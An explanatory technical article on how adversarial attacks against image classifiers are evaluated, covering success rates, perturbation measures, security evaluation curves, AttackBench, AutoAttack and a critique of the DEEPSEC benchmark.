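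Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, because nobody can try every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBlack* notes that computing the true value exactly is NP-hard for Lp balls even with a single-layer network, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly, but a better attack would fool it on some of them. On the MNIST network where random search beat PGD, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 43 percentage points.

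A success rate is also meaningful only alongside the attack's budget, the limit on how much it can change the input. In the 2018 tests by Wei and colleagues, FGSM mostly failed with a step of 0.05 and mostly succeeded with a step of 0.2. Without a budget, an attacker can keep enlarging the change until the label flips. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate for attacks that have no budget.

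A minimum-norm attack can still be measured by its success rate at a given budget. Dong and colleagues restore the original image whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget, so the attempt counts as a failure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead fix the success rate at 90% and report the smallest budget that achieves it.

An attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the model. With a step of 0.2, FGSM succeeded on about 90% of the digits in the 2018 tests. In Wei and colleagues' 2020 evaluation of 15 attacks, FGSM with a larger step of 0.3 succeeded on only 46% of digits against a different MNIST network.

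### Wrong labels that the attacker didn't choose

A targeted attack can miss its target and still cause an error. The misclassification rate counts every attacked input that gets a wrong label, while the success rate counts only those that get the label the attacker wanted. The two rates are equal for untargeted attacks.

A targeted attack may rarely produce its target class and still cause many errors. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with a single targeted step towards the class that the model considered least likely. The step never produced that class, but it made the model mislabel 91 of the photographs, nearly as many as the 99 it mislabelled after an ordinary untargeted step.

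The choice of target matters as much as the choice of algorithm. On MNIST, the 2020 evaluation found these targeted success rates:

| Attack | Most likely wrong class | Next class by number | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted FGSM | 61% | 21% | 10% |
| Targeted BIM | 97% | 80% | 64% |
| Saliency map | 96% | 72% | 49% |

Reporting only the first column can make a weak attack look strong. For example, targeted FGSM towards the most likely class does better than the saliency-map attack towards the least likely class.

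Per-class success is the success rate among images of one true class. In the 2018 tests, with a step of 0.2, it ranged from 77.1% for the "2"s to 99.5% for the "1"s. An overall rate can pool all images or average the class rates. On MNIST the two methods agree, at about 90%, because the ten classes are similar in size. But in one dataset used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, two of the ten classes hold 49% of the images. An attack that always worked on those two classes and never on the rest would have a success rate of 49% if the images were pooled and 20% if the class rates were averaged.

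### Confidence in the wrong class

Two attacks with equal success rates can differ in how much probability the model assigns to the wrong class. That probability may be just high enough to change the prediction under one attack and close to 1 under the other. The mean confidence in the wrong class captures this difference by averaging the probability of that class over the successful examples.

Wei and colleagues also measure how far the wrong class's probability exceeds those of the true class and the runner-up. When the saliency-map attack targeted the least likely class on CIFAR-10, the wrong class had an average probability of 0.39, which was 0.22 above the true class and 0.10 above the runner-up. The true class therefore averaged about 0.17 and the runner-up about 0.29, so the runner-up was often a third class. A defender who took the model's second answer instead of its first would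 often still be wrong.

Another measure compares the model's confidence in the wrong class with its original confidence in the true class. It adds almost no information here because the original confidence was close to 1 on nearly every image, so the result is roughly one minus the mean confidence in the wrong class. The table of results lists both measures.

How confident the model becomes depends largely on when the attack stops. DeepFool and the saliency-map attack stop about as soon as the label changes, and their mean confidences on CIFAR-10 were 0.74 and, for the two targets, 0.54 and 0.39. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps going until the wrong class leads by κ. In their ImageNet tests, Wei and colleagues set κ to 5. If the wrong class leads each of nine rivals by 5 logits, its probability is at least

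$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-5}} \approx 0.94$$

whatever the image. With 999 rivals the guaranteed minimum is only 0.13. A high mean confidence can thus be a consequence of the setting, which the attacker pays for with a larger perturbation.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 has an entropy of zero. If two classes have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their terms are 0.46 and 0.26, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. Classes with a probability of zero add nothing. The maximum for ten classes is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, reached when each class has a probability of 0.1.

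Entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. If the true class is listed first, the prediction (0.2, 0.8) is wrong and (0.8, 0.2) is correct, but both have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability, and an image near a decision boundary can be on either the correct or the wrong side of it.

Entropy can still rise along with success when an attack gradually moves images towards the boundary, as Wei and colleagues found for untargeted FGSM in 2018. Unaltered digits had an average entropy of around 10⁻⁷ bits. A step of 0.05 raised it to between 0.54 and 2.26, depending on the digit, and a step of 0.2 raised it to between 2.44 and 3.27. At the larger step, the "1"s had both the highest success rate and the highest entropy, and the "2"s had the lowest of both. For the other digits, the rankings by success rate and entropy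 agreed less closely. The "8"s had the third-lowest success rate but an entropy of 3.11, above the 2.96 of the "6"s, on which the attack succeeded far more often. The rank correlation over the ten digits is about 0.6.

An entropy of 3.27 is almost the maximum, so the model spread its probability almost evenly across the classes. FGSM doesn't always have this effect. In the 2020 evaluation, the MNIST network gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.92 on the images where FGSM fooled it, so the average entropy on those images was at most 0.65 bits.

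For the targeted saliency-map attack, Wei and colleagues report no linear relation between entropy and success, and give two reasons. First, each step sets a pixel to full white, which can move the model directly from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in another. Second, some digits resemble each other. The attack turned "6"s into "5"s more often than into "3"s (38% against 22%), but with lower entropy.

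Their figures for the "1"s fit the claim less well. Entropy was lowest for "6" and "0", the two targets that the attack almost never reached, and highest for the three it reached most often. But entropy ranged only from 0.017 to 0.069 bits, and even a prediction of (0.992, 0.008) has an entropy of 0.067 bits. The model assigned nearly all the probability to one class in almost every case, whether it was right or wrong, so entropy is of little practical use for judging this attack.

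### The size of the change

In 2018 Wei and colleagues proposed the degree of change, which expresses each perturbation relative to the image and averages over $N$ attacked images:

$$\text{DoC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|r_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

Their worked example doesn't follow this formula. For a change to 30 pixels of an MNIST image, they compute 30/784, or 3.8%. But the L0 norm of an image is the number of its pixels that aren't black, since black has the value 0. For a digit drawn with 150 such pixels, the formula would give 30/150, or 20%. Their published L0 figures, like the attack's limit of 15%, are shares of all 784 pixels.

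In L2, the formula makes the same perturbation count for more on an image with a smaller norm, such as a thin or faint digit. A perturbation of size 1 is 10% of an image with norm 10 but 20% of an image with norm 5.

The group's later definitions vary. The formula for the 15-attack evaluation again divides by the norm of the image, but the L2 results are distances without that division. For example, changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.016 gives an L2 distance of 0.89, close to the FGSM entry of 0.865 at that step size. The ImageNet paper defines the size of the change as its root mean square. Its value for BIM is 1.186, although a limit of 0.004 per pixel allows at most 1.02 on the 0–255 scale. Readers can compare entries within each table, but not between tables.

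Dividing by the number of pixels can reverse a trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several resolutions, trained separate models at each resolution, and measured the mean squared change needed for 90% attack success. For one model trained on pictures of vegetable seeds, the required change was 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 by 64 pixels and 6.63 × 10⁻⁶ at 400 by 400. They conclude from many such results that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows. Multiplying these figures by the number of values and taking the square root gives L2 sizes of 0.60 and 1.78. The larger image needs less than a quarter of the mean squared change but three times the L2 distance, so the same data would support the opposite conclusion in L2. The average per value is probably the better guide to visibility.

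### Visibility

Perceptual measures are meant to estimate how different two images look. Wei and colleagues use two, structural similarity and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is 10 log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared change. A root-mean-square change of 1% of the brightness range gives 40 decibels, and a change of 10% gives 20. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is the L2 distance on another scale, so it adds no information about human vision. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and structure, but it has also failed to match people's judgements.

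Sometimes another program inspects the altered images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of altered images that a detector misses, which gives the success rate under detection. If an attack succeeds on 95% of images and the detector misses 20% of the altered images, this rate is 19%, provided the detector does equally well on successful and failed attacks. An attack with a lower raw success rate could score higher if its changes were harder to detect.

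### Time, iterations and passes

Time per example is easy to measure, but it depends on the hardware and the code. In 2018 Wei and colleagues timed untargeted FGSM at 0.53 seconds per image and the saliency-map attack at 3.7 seconds. In their later evaluation, on a machine with a graphics processor, FGSM took 0.002 seconds on MNIST, although it computes one gradient in both cases. Times are therefore comparable only within one set-up, and even there a careless implementation can make an attack look slow.

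The number of iterations an attack needs doesn't depend on the machine it runs on. Dong and colleagues use this number, or the number of queries, to measure attack strength. They consider a defence more resistant if the same attack needs 100 iterations rather than 10 to break it completely. But what counts as an iteration differs between algorithms. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks run the model forward once and backward once per iteration, while others add restarts or an inner search for good settings.

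Researchers measure an attack's computation by counting forward and backward passes through the network. A PGD run of 100 iterations takes 200 passes, and ten restarts take 2,000. A Carlini–Wagner attack that runs 1,000 iterations for each of five values of its constant takes 10,000. With ten classes, FAB makes about ten backward passes per iteration, while random search makes none.

### Averages over successes

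Averaging an attack's distances over only its own successes can make a weaker attack look better. Suppose attack A fools a model on four images, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack B fools it on only the first two, at 1.2 and 2.2. A's mean distance is 2.5 and B's is 1.7, even though B needs a larger change than A on both images where it succeeds. B's mean is lower because it leaves out the two harder images, on which B failed.

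One remedy is to compare only the images on which both attacks succeeded. A's average distance is then 1.5 and B's is still 1.7, which is the right order, but this ignores A's two extra successes. Another remedy is to treat a failure as an infinite distance and report the budget needed to succeed on a given share of the images. For half of them, A needs 2 and B needs 2.2. For three quarters, A needs 3 and no budget is enough for B. The median distance is a measure of this kind when it includes the failures, and so is the 90% threshold of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

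Some researchers record a failed attack's change as the limit at which the attack stopped. With a limit of 5, B's mean becomes 3.35, and with a limit of 10 it becomes 5.85, so the mean depends partly on the limit. The 2018 tests by Wei and colleagues have this problem. For turning "1"s into "0"s, they report a degree of change of 15.0% and a success rate of 0.1%, or about one image in 1,135. The 15.0% is the attack's limit on changed pixels, which failed attempts repeatedly reached. It shows that the target is hard for this attack, but not how many pixels a successful attack would need to change.

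### Fifteen attacks compared

The 2020 evaluation by Wei and colleagues covers three untargeted attacks and six targeted ones, each of which they aimed both at the most likely wrong class and at the least likely. They attacked the first 100 test images that the model had classified correctly, or the first 2,000 for targeted FGSM and targeted BIM. Neither network had a defence. The MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.4% and the CIFAR-10 network 94.8%. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with "most" and "least" for the two targets:

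| Attack | Success | Misclassified | Confidence | L∞ | L2 | Share changed | Structural similarity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.016 | 0.865 | 99.6% | 0.973 | 0.021 |
| BIM | 92% | 92% | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.369 | 92.4% | 0.995 | 0.154 |
| DeepFool | 98% | 98% | 0.74 | 0.028 | 0.238 | 99.1% | 0.997 | 0.283 |
| Targeted FGSM, most | 82.2% | 88.6% | 0.93 | 0.016 | 0.865 | 99.5% | 0.974 | 0.009 |
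| Targeted FGSM, least | 5.2% | 72.6% | 0.63 | 0.016 | 0.862 | 99.1% | 0.974 | 0.006 |
| Targeted BIM, most | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.365 | 91.9% | 0.996 | 0.045 |
| Targeted BIM, least | 38.6% | 46.4% | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0.358 | 91.2% | 0.996 | 0.046 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, most | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.326 | 84.1% | 0.995 | 236 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, least | 100% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.528 | 90.8% | 0.989 | 243 |
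| Carlini–Wagner L2, most | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.207 | 42.8% | 0.998 | 5.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, least | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.041 | 0.357 | 61.0% | 0.995 | 7.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, most | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.574 | 1.566 | 1.1% | 0.962 | 355 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, least | 100% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.695 | 2.518 | 2.4% | 0.914 | 357 |
| Saliency map, most | 100% | 100% | 0.54 | 0.845 | 3.739 | 1.8% | 0.855 | 4.9 |
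| Saliency map, least | 99% | 100% | 0.39 | 0.901 | 5.468 | 3.6% | 0.767 | 9.9 |

Two attacks in the table can be ranked if they use the same norm and one does at least as well as the other with a smaller change or a harder goal. BIM had a higher success rate than FGSM with half the L∞ change. On MNIST, where both could change a pixel by up to 0.3, BIM succeeded 91% of the time and FGSM 46%. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack found smaller L2 perturbations than DeepFool, even though it had to reach a particular class and DeepFool could reach any wrong class. However, it took about twenty times as long.

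The L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 1.1% of the image, compared with 1.8% for the saliency-map attack, but it took 355 seconds rather than 5. Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker cares more about a small change or a short running time.

The L∞ column mixes settings with results. FGSM's 0.016 is a step size the researchers chose, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's 0.009 is an average of what its search found. The Carlini–Wagner attacks reached 100% success without a fixed budget, so that rate can't be compared with FGSM's 85% at 0.016. On MNIST, the L∞ version had an average size of 0.204 towards the most likely class. This average guarantees that at least about a third of the images needed less than 0.3, the limit for FGSM. The true share is probably much higher, but the table doesn't include it.

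The table also gives no basis for ranking attacks across norms. On MNIST, each of the three Carlini–Wagner variants had the smallest perturbation of the three in its own norm, as expected, since each minimises a different norm. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) objects to the same practice in another benchmark, which scored every attack on every measure without tuning it for that measure. It also calls an average over different threat models "completely uninformative", and an average over the table's 15 rows would be such a figure.

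Averages can mislead when comparing attacks. Targeted BIM and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, both aimed at the least likely class, had mean L2 sizes of 0.358 and 0.357 and practically equal structural similarities. Targeted BIM was 160 times faster, but it missed its target on 61% of the images.

The MNIST half of the evaluation contains two errors. The first is in the PSNR values, which make the attacks look far less visible than they were. The PSNR for FGSM is given as 40.4 decibels, which would mean a root-mean-square change of about 1% of the brightness range, but the L2 size of 5.94 in the same row implies a change of 21% and a PSNR of 13.5 decibels. The formula gives the printed value if the L2 size is used in place of the mean squared change and the maximum is set to 255, and the other PSNR entries fit the same mistake. The second error is the L2 size of 0.359 for the Carlini–Wagner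 L0 attack, which has a listed L∞ size of 0.986. A perturbation's L2 size can't be smaller than its L∞ size, and 3.59 would fit the rest of the row.

MNIST has only 14 rows because Wei and colleagues left out DeepFool, which produced unrecognisable digits. Such digits aren't adversarial examples by definition, but an automatic success rate would have counted them as successes.

Most of the rates are also based on 100 images. At that sample size, a measured 46% is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 56%, and a measured 100% with one as low as about 96%. The differences between 98%, 99% and 100% in the table are therefore too small to rank DeepFool, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini–Wagner attacks by success.

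## Comparing attacks on equal terms

A fair comparison tests every attack on the same models and images, with the same amount of computation. It also has to cover more than one budget, because the ranking of attacks can change with the budget.

### Robust accuracy at every budget

A security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. If attack $a$ needs a perturbation of size $d_a(x)$ to fool the model on image $x$, the curve at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that need more than $\varepsilon$:

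$$\rho_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{d_a(x_i) > \varepsilon\}$$

An image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy. An image on which the attack fails has an infinite distance. A stronger attack makes the curve drop at smaller distances.

A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve in one run, because the researcher only has to sort the distances. With a fixed-budget attack, the researcher has to search for the smallest budget that works on each image, as Dong and colleagues did for their curves.

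Suppose a model labels three images correctly. Attack A needs distances of 1, 4 and 3 to fool it, and attack B needs 2, 2 and 3. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack, and under an attacker who runs both and keeps the smaller perturbation for each image:

| Budget | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
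| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test at a budget of 1 would favour A, and a test at 2 or 3 would favour B.

The curve can also reveal a faulty attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that success never falls as the budget grows, and that it reaches 100% when there is no limit, since an unlimited attacker could replace the image with one of another class. Some claims of robustness are impossible for a similar reason. The median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a defence can't have a median adversarial distance of 9 or more.

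### From the curve to a score

Cinà and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, up to a limit $\varepsilon_0$:

$$\text{AUSEC}_a(\varepsilon_0) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

This area equals the average distance over all images, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. With $\varepsilon_0 = 3$, A's area is (1 + 3 + 3)/3 and B's is (2 + 2 + 3)/3, so both are 7/3.

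Areas from different models aren't comparable, because a model with low clean accuracy starts with a lower curve. The benchmark AttackBench therefore compares each attack with a reference, $a^*$, which takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. In the example, these distances are 1, 2 and 3, and the reference's area is 2. The limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the reference brings the model's accuracy to zero, here 3. With $\rho$ for the clean accuracy, an attack's local optimality is

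$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{AUSEC}_a(\varepsilon_0)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{AUSEC}_{a^*}(\varepsilon_0)}$$

An attack that never succeeds within the limit has an area of $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1. A and B both score (3 − 7/3)/(3 − 2) = 2/3, although A is better on the first image and B on the second.

The score can also be calculated image by image. For each image that the model classifies correctly before the attack, the attack's points are $\varepsilon_0$ minus its distance, or zero if the distance is larger than $\varepsilon_0$. A gets 2, 0 and 0 points, B gets 1, 1 and 0, and the reference gets 2, 1 and 0. An attack's score is its total divided by the reference's total.

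The score depends heavily on the hardest image, which sets $\varepsilon_0$ for all the others. If both attacks needed a distance of 30 on the third image, A would score 96% and B 98%. If a third attack fooled the model on that image at a distance of 2.5, and did no better than A and B on the other two, A would score 75% and B 50%. The order of A and B differs between these cases, although their results on the first two images are the same. In a test with thousands of images, the hardest image contributes little to the totals but still sets $\varepsilon_0$. A small difference in score is therefore a weak reason to prefer one attack.

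Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over a set of $M$ models:

$$\xi^{\text{global}}_a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_{a,m}$$

Averaging over models prevents an attack from ranking first merely because it suits one network.

### How AttackBench tests the attacks

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original authors. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on the whole CIFAR-10 test set against five models: an undefended network, a network trained for provable robustness, two adversarially trained networks, and a network whose defence obscures the gradient.

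The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images and four models, one undefended and three adversarially trained. To save computation, they covered only 35 implementations, leaving out those that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet rankings therefore include only attacks already selected for their performance on CIFAR-10.

AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, which allows 1,000 steps for an attack that uses one of each per step. It enforces the limit without changing the attack's code, using a wrapper around the model that counts the passes and records the smallest successful perturbation found so far. After the 2,000th pass, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish its run but can't make further progress. Recording the smallest successful perturbation also corrects for implementations that return only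 their last one.

Fixed-budget attacks must split the 2,000 passes across ten runs at different budgets, which leaves PGD about 100 steps per run. The attacks keep their default settings, with one main exception. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack default to 10,000 steps in each of several runs, so Cinà and colleagues shortened them to fit the cap. The benchmark therefore measures what an attack achieves with moderate computation and no tuning, rather than the best result an expert could get with it.

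### Which attacks come out on top

These are the two attacks with the highest global optimality for each norm on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

On ImageNet, σ-zero again leads for L0, with 99.8%, and DDN for L2. APGD leads for L1 with 98%, but takes about three times as long as PDPGD, which reaches 97.3%. Targeted APGD, which aims for several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result, leads for L∞ with 99.2%.

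APGD ranked high even though it is a fixed-budget attack and had to find minimum distances through the search over budgets. The search chose a budget for each image, which makes overshooting less of a problem, and with it even FGSM reached 62.9% for L∞ on CIFAR-10.

No attack reached 100%, so even the best ones missed smaller perturbations that others found. An attack that scores near 100% may still be far from the true minimum, because the reference contains only distances that the tested attacks found. The reference is also weaker where fewer attacks were tested, and CIFAR-10 had only six implementations for L0, compared with 42 for L2. The scores of 98.4% for σ-zero and 92.9% for DDN therefore don't show that σ-zero is closer to the true minimum in its norm than DDN is in its own.

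An average over models can also hide large differences. VFGA, an L0 attack that needs few passes, ranked fourth of the six implementations on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a local score of 66.9%, but second on the provably trained network, with 94.3%. Its overall success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet, so its speed is of limited use there.

Cinà and colleagues note that almost all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and that none of the first-placed attacks uses a constant step size, but they didn't test these features separately. BIM, which uses a constant step size, was only three points behind the leader for L∞ on CIFAR-10. Members of the team helped to develop σ-zero, FMN and DDN, so they had a stake in the ranking. They published the benchmark's code, so others can repeat the tests.

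### One attack, several scores

The choice of implementation sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In the L∞ tests on ImageNet, APGD scored 39.1% with its original code and 97% with the version in AdvLib, one of the six libraries. The L2 scores were 36.2% and 95.9%. The original code used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio.

Cinà and colleagues report this difference in the losses but didn't test whether it caused the gap. It plausibly did, because cross-entropy can favour the wrong images and its gradient can vanish. However, the two versions had similar scores on CIFAR-10, so the loss alone may not explain the ImageNet results. Ranking APGD by the 39.1% alone would place it far below attacks that it can match.

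In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The low score comes from a default setting that suits the benchmark badly rather than a weakness in the algorithm. The toolbox starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, and the extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches the smaller budgets. In a test at a single budget with no cap on passes, the extra starts could only help.

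Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient in one pass, so the two-pass versions complete fewer steps under the cap.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. For example, one library's version of FMN for L0 could crash while projecting the perturbation. If a comparison takes each attack from whichever library is convenient, its ranking may reflect how the attacks were programmed rather than how well the methods work.

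### Counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it

A researcher who tests a defence wants to know how many images remain safe from every attack, rather than which attack is best on average. Let $x_i^a$ be the image that attack $a$ makes from $x_i$ within the budget. There are two ways to combine the attacks in a set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i^a) = y_i\}}_{\text{per-input worst case}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i^a) = y_i\}}_{\text{best single attack}}$$

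On the left, an image counts as safe only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. On the right, the researcher computes accuracy under each attack and reports the lowest.

Suppose one attack breaks the first and second of four images, and another breaks the second and third. Each leaves accuracy at 50%, so the right-hand figure is 50%. An attacker who can try both breaks three images, so the left-hand figure is 25%. AttackBench's reference applies the same idea to distances.

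In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the per-input worst case because it is always at least as informative about a defence as separate rates for each attack. It also gives each defence a single figure, so two defences can be compared even when one does better against attack X and the other against attack Y, provided that both face the same attacks under the same threat model. Adding a stronger attack may still change their order.

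Results for each image can also reveal gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, so a gradient attack should rarely fail on an image a gradient-free attack can break. If it often does, the gradient attack needs to be fixed.

Combining attacks is worthwhile only if they are different. PGD and BIM differ only in their starting point, so they will mostly break the same images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also concede that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-input worst case.

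### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this principle into a fixed test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps;
- targeted APGD with a version of the difference-of-logits ratio, run for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes;
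- targeted FAB, with the same number of steps and classes;
- Square Attack, the random search, with 5,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, the nine classes are all the classes except the correct one. On datasets with more classes, they are the nine incorrect classes with the highest scores on the original image. The two APGD parts alone can take 2,000 passes per image, the most AttackBench allows an attack.

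Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose predictions involve no randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation.

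These are some of the results for L∞ attacks, in percent. The last column gives the accuracy that the defence's own authors reported. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for the defence by Xiao and colleagues, and 8/255 for the rest:

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's group, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
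| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Madry's group, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

The defence by Pang and colleagues shows the danger of relying on one attack. APGD with cross-entropy left the defence with an accuracy of 89.48%, while two other attacks succeeded on every image. Against the defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed on every image, and random search did better than all three gradient attacks. Gradient masking produces this pattern, and Cinà and colleagues use Xiao's defence in AttackBench as their example of obscured gradients.

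Combining the attacks usually lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack does. Across the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main table, the difference is less than one percentage point for 41 and at most 2.17 points. The largest difference is for Wang and Zhang's model, where at least 217 of the 10,000 test images withstood FAB but were misclassified under at least one other attack.

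Most of the benefit therefore comes from including an attack that works on the model being tested, and nobody can know beforehand which attack that will be. Targeted APGD was usually the strongest on CIFAR-10, and Square Attack was the strongest on MNIST. Targeted APGD was also the most dependable. It always left a model's accuracy less than 12 points above what the best attack achieved, whereas the gap for APGD with cross-entropy reached 89 points.

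Some defences add randomness, so the same altered image may fool the model in one run and not in the next. For these, Croce and Hein averaged the APGD gradient over 20 computations and repeated the evaluation five times. They left FAB out of the ensemble because it returns images so close to the boundary that a slight change in the model can restore the correct label. All nine accuracies were again lower than those the original papers reported.

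Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack, which allows for stronger attacks that researchers find later. A fixed set of attacks isn't tailored to how a new defence works, so an evaluation also needs adaptive attacks, which researchers design using knowledge of the defence.

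### How DEEPSEC went wrong

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, was an earlier attempt to compare attacks and defences under uniform conditions. It tested 16 attacks against 13 defences. Nicholas Carlini of Google argues in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* that errors in DEEPSEC's design and code invalidate most of its conclusions.

The central error was that Ling and colleagues tested defended models on adversarial examples made for undefended ones, but described this as a white-box evaluation. It was a transfer attack without any queries to the target. A defence could do well because the images didn't transfer, even if an attack on the defended model itself would have succeeded every time.

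DEEPSEC then averaged each defence's results over the attacks, which put a defence called NAT first on CIFAR-10. Other researchers, using their own attacks, had found NAT weaker than the adversarial training of Madry's group. An average can make a defence look much more robust than it is. In AutoAttack's tests, the four attacks left the defence by Xiao and colleagues with accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, an average of 43%, but an attacker who tries all four on each input reduces its accuracy to 18.5%.

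Several of DEEPSEC's attacks were also weaker than they should have been. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded on 82.4% of images, compared with 100% in earlier work. Its version of Madry's adversarial training was faulty too, because it mixed unaltered images into the training, used too small a network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

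One comparison in DEEPSEC failed because the success rates had different denominators. The paper reported rates of 39% for a single-step attack towards the least likely class and 16.3% for its iterative version, which should be the stronger attack. But it tested each attack only on those of its images that had already fooled the undefended model, which numbered 134 for the single-step attack and 1,000 for the iterative one. The single-step attack therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images, and the iterative attack on 163.

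DEEPSEC gave no error bars either. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If other attacks vary as much, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between 30.4% and 66% is 35.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A security evaluation curve would have revealed at least one fault in DEEPSEC. In one of its tables, an attacker on MNIST succeeds less often with an L∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, although every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one.

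Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. He concludes that the main results are valid only as measurements of how well adversarial examples transfer. He adds that correct, open-source versions of all five already existed, so Ling and colleagues could have found the errors by comparing their results with those versions.

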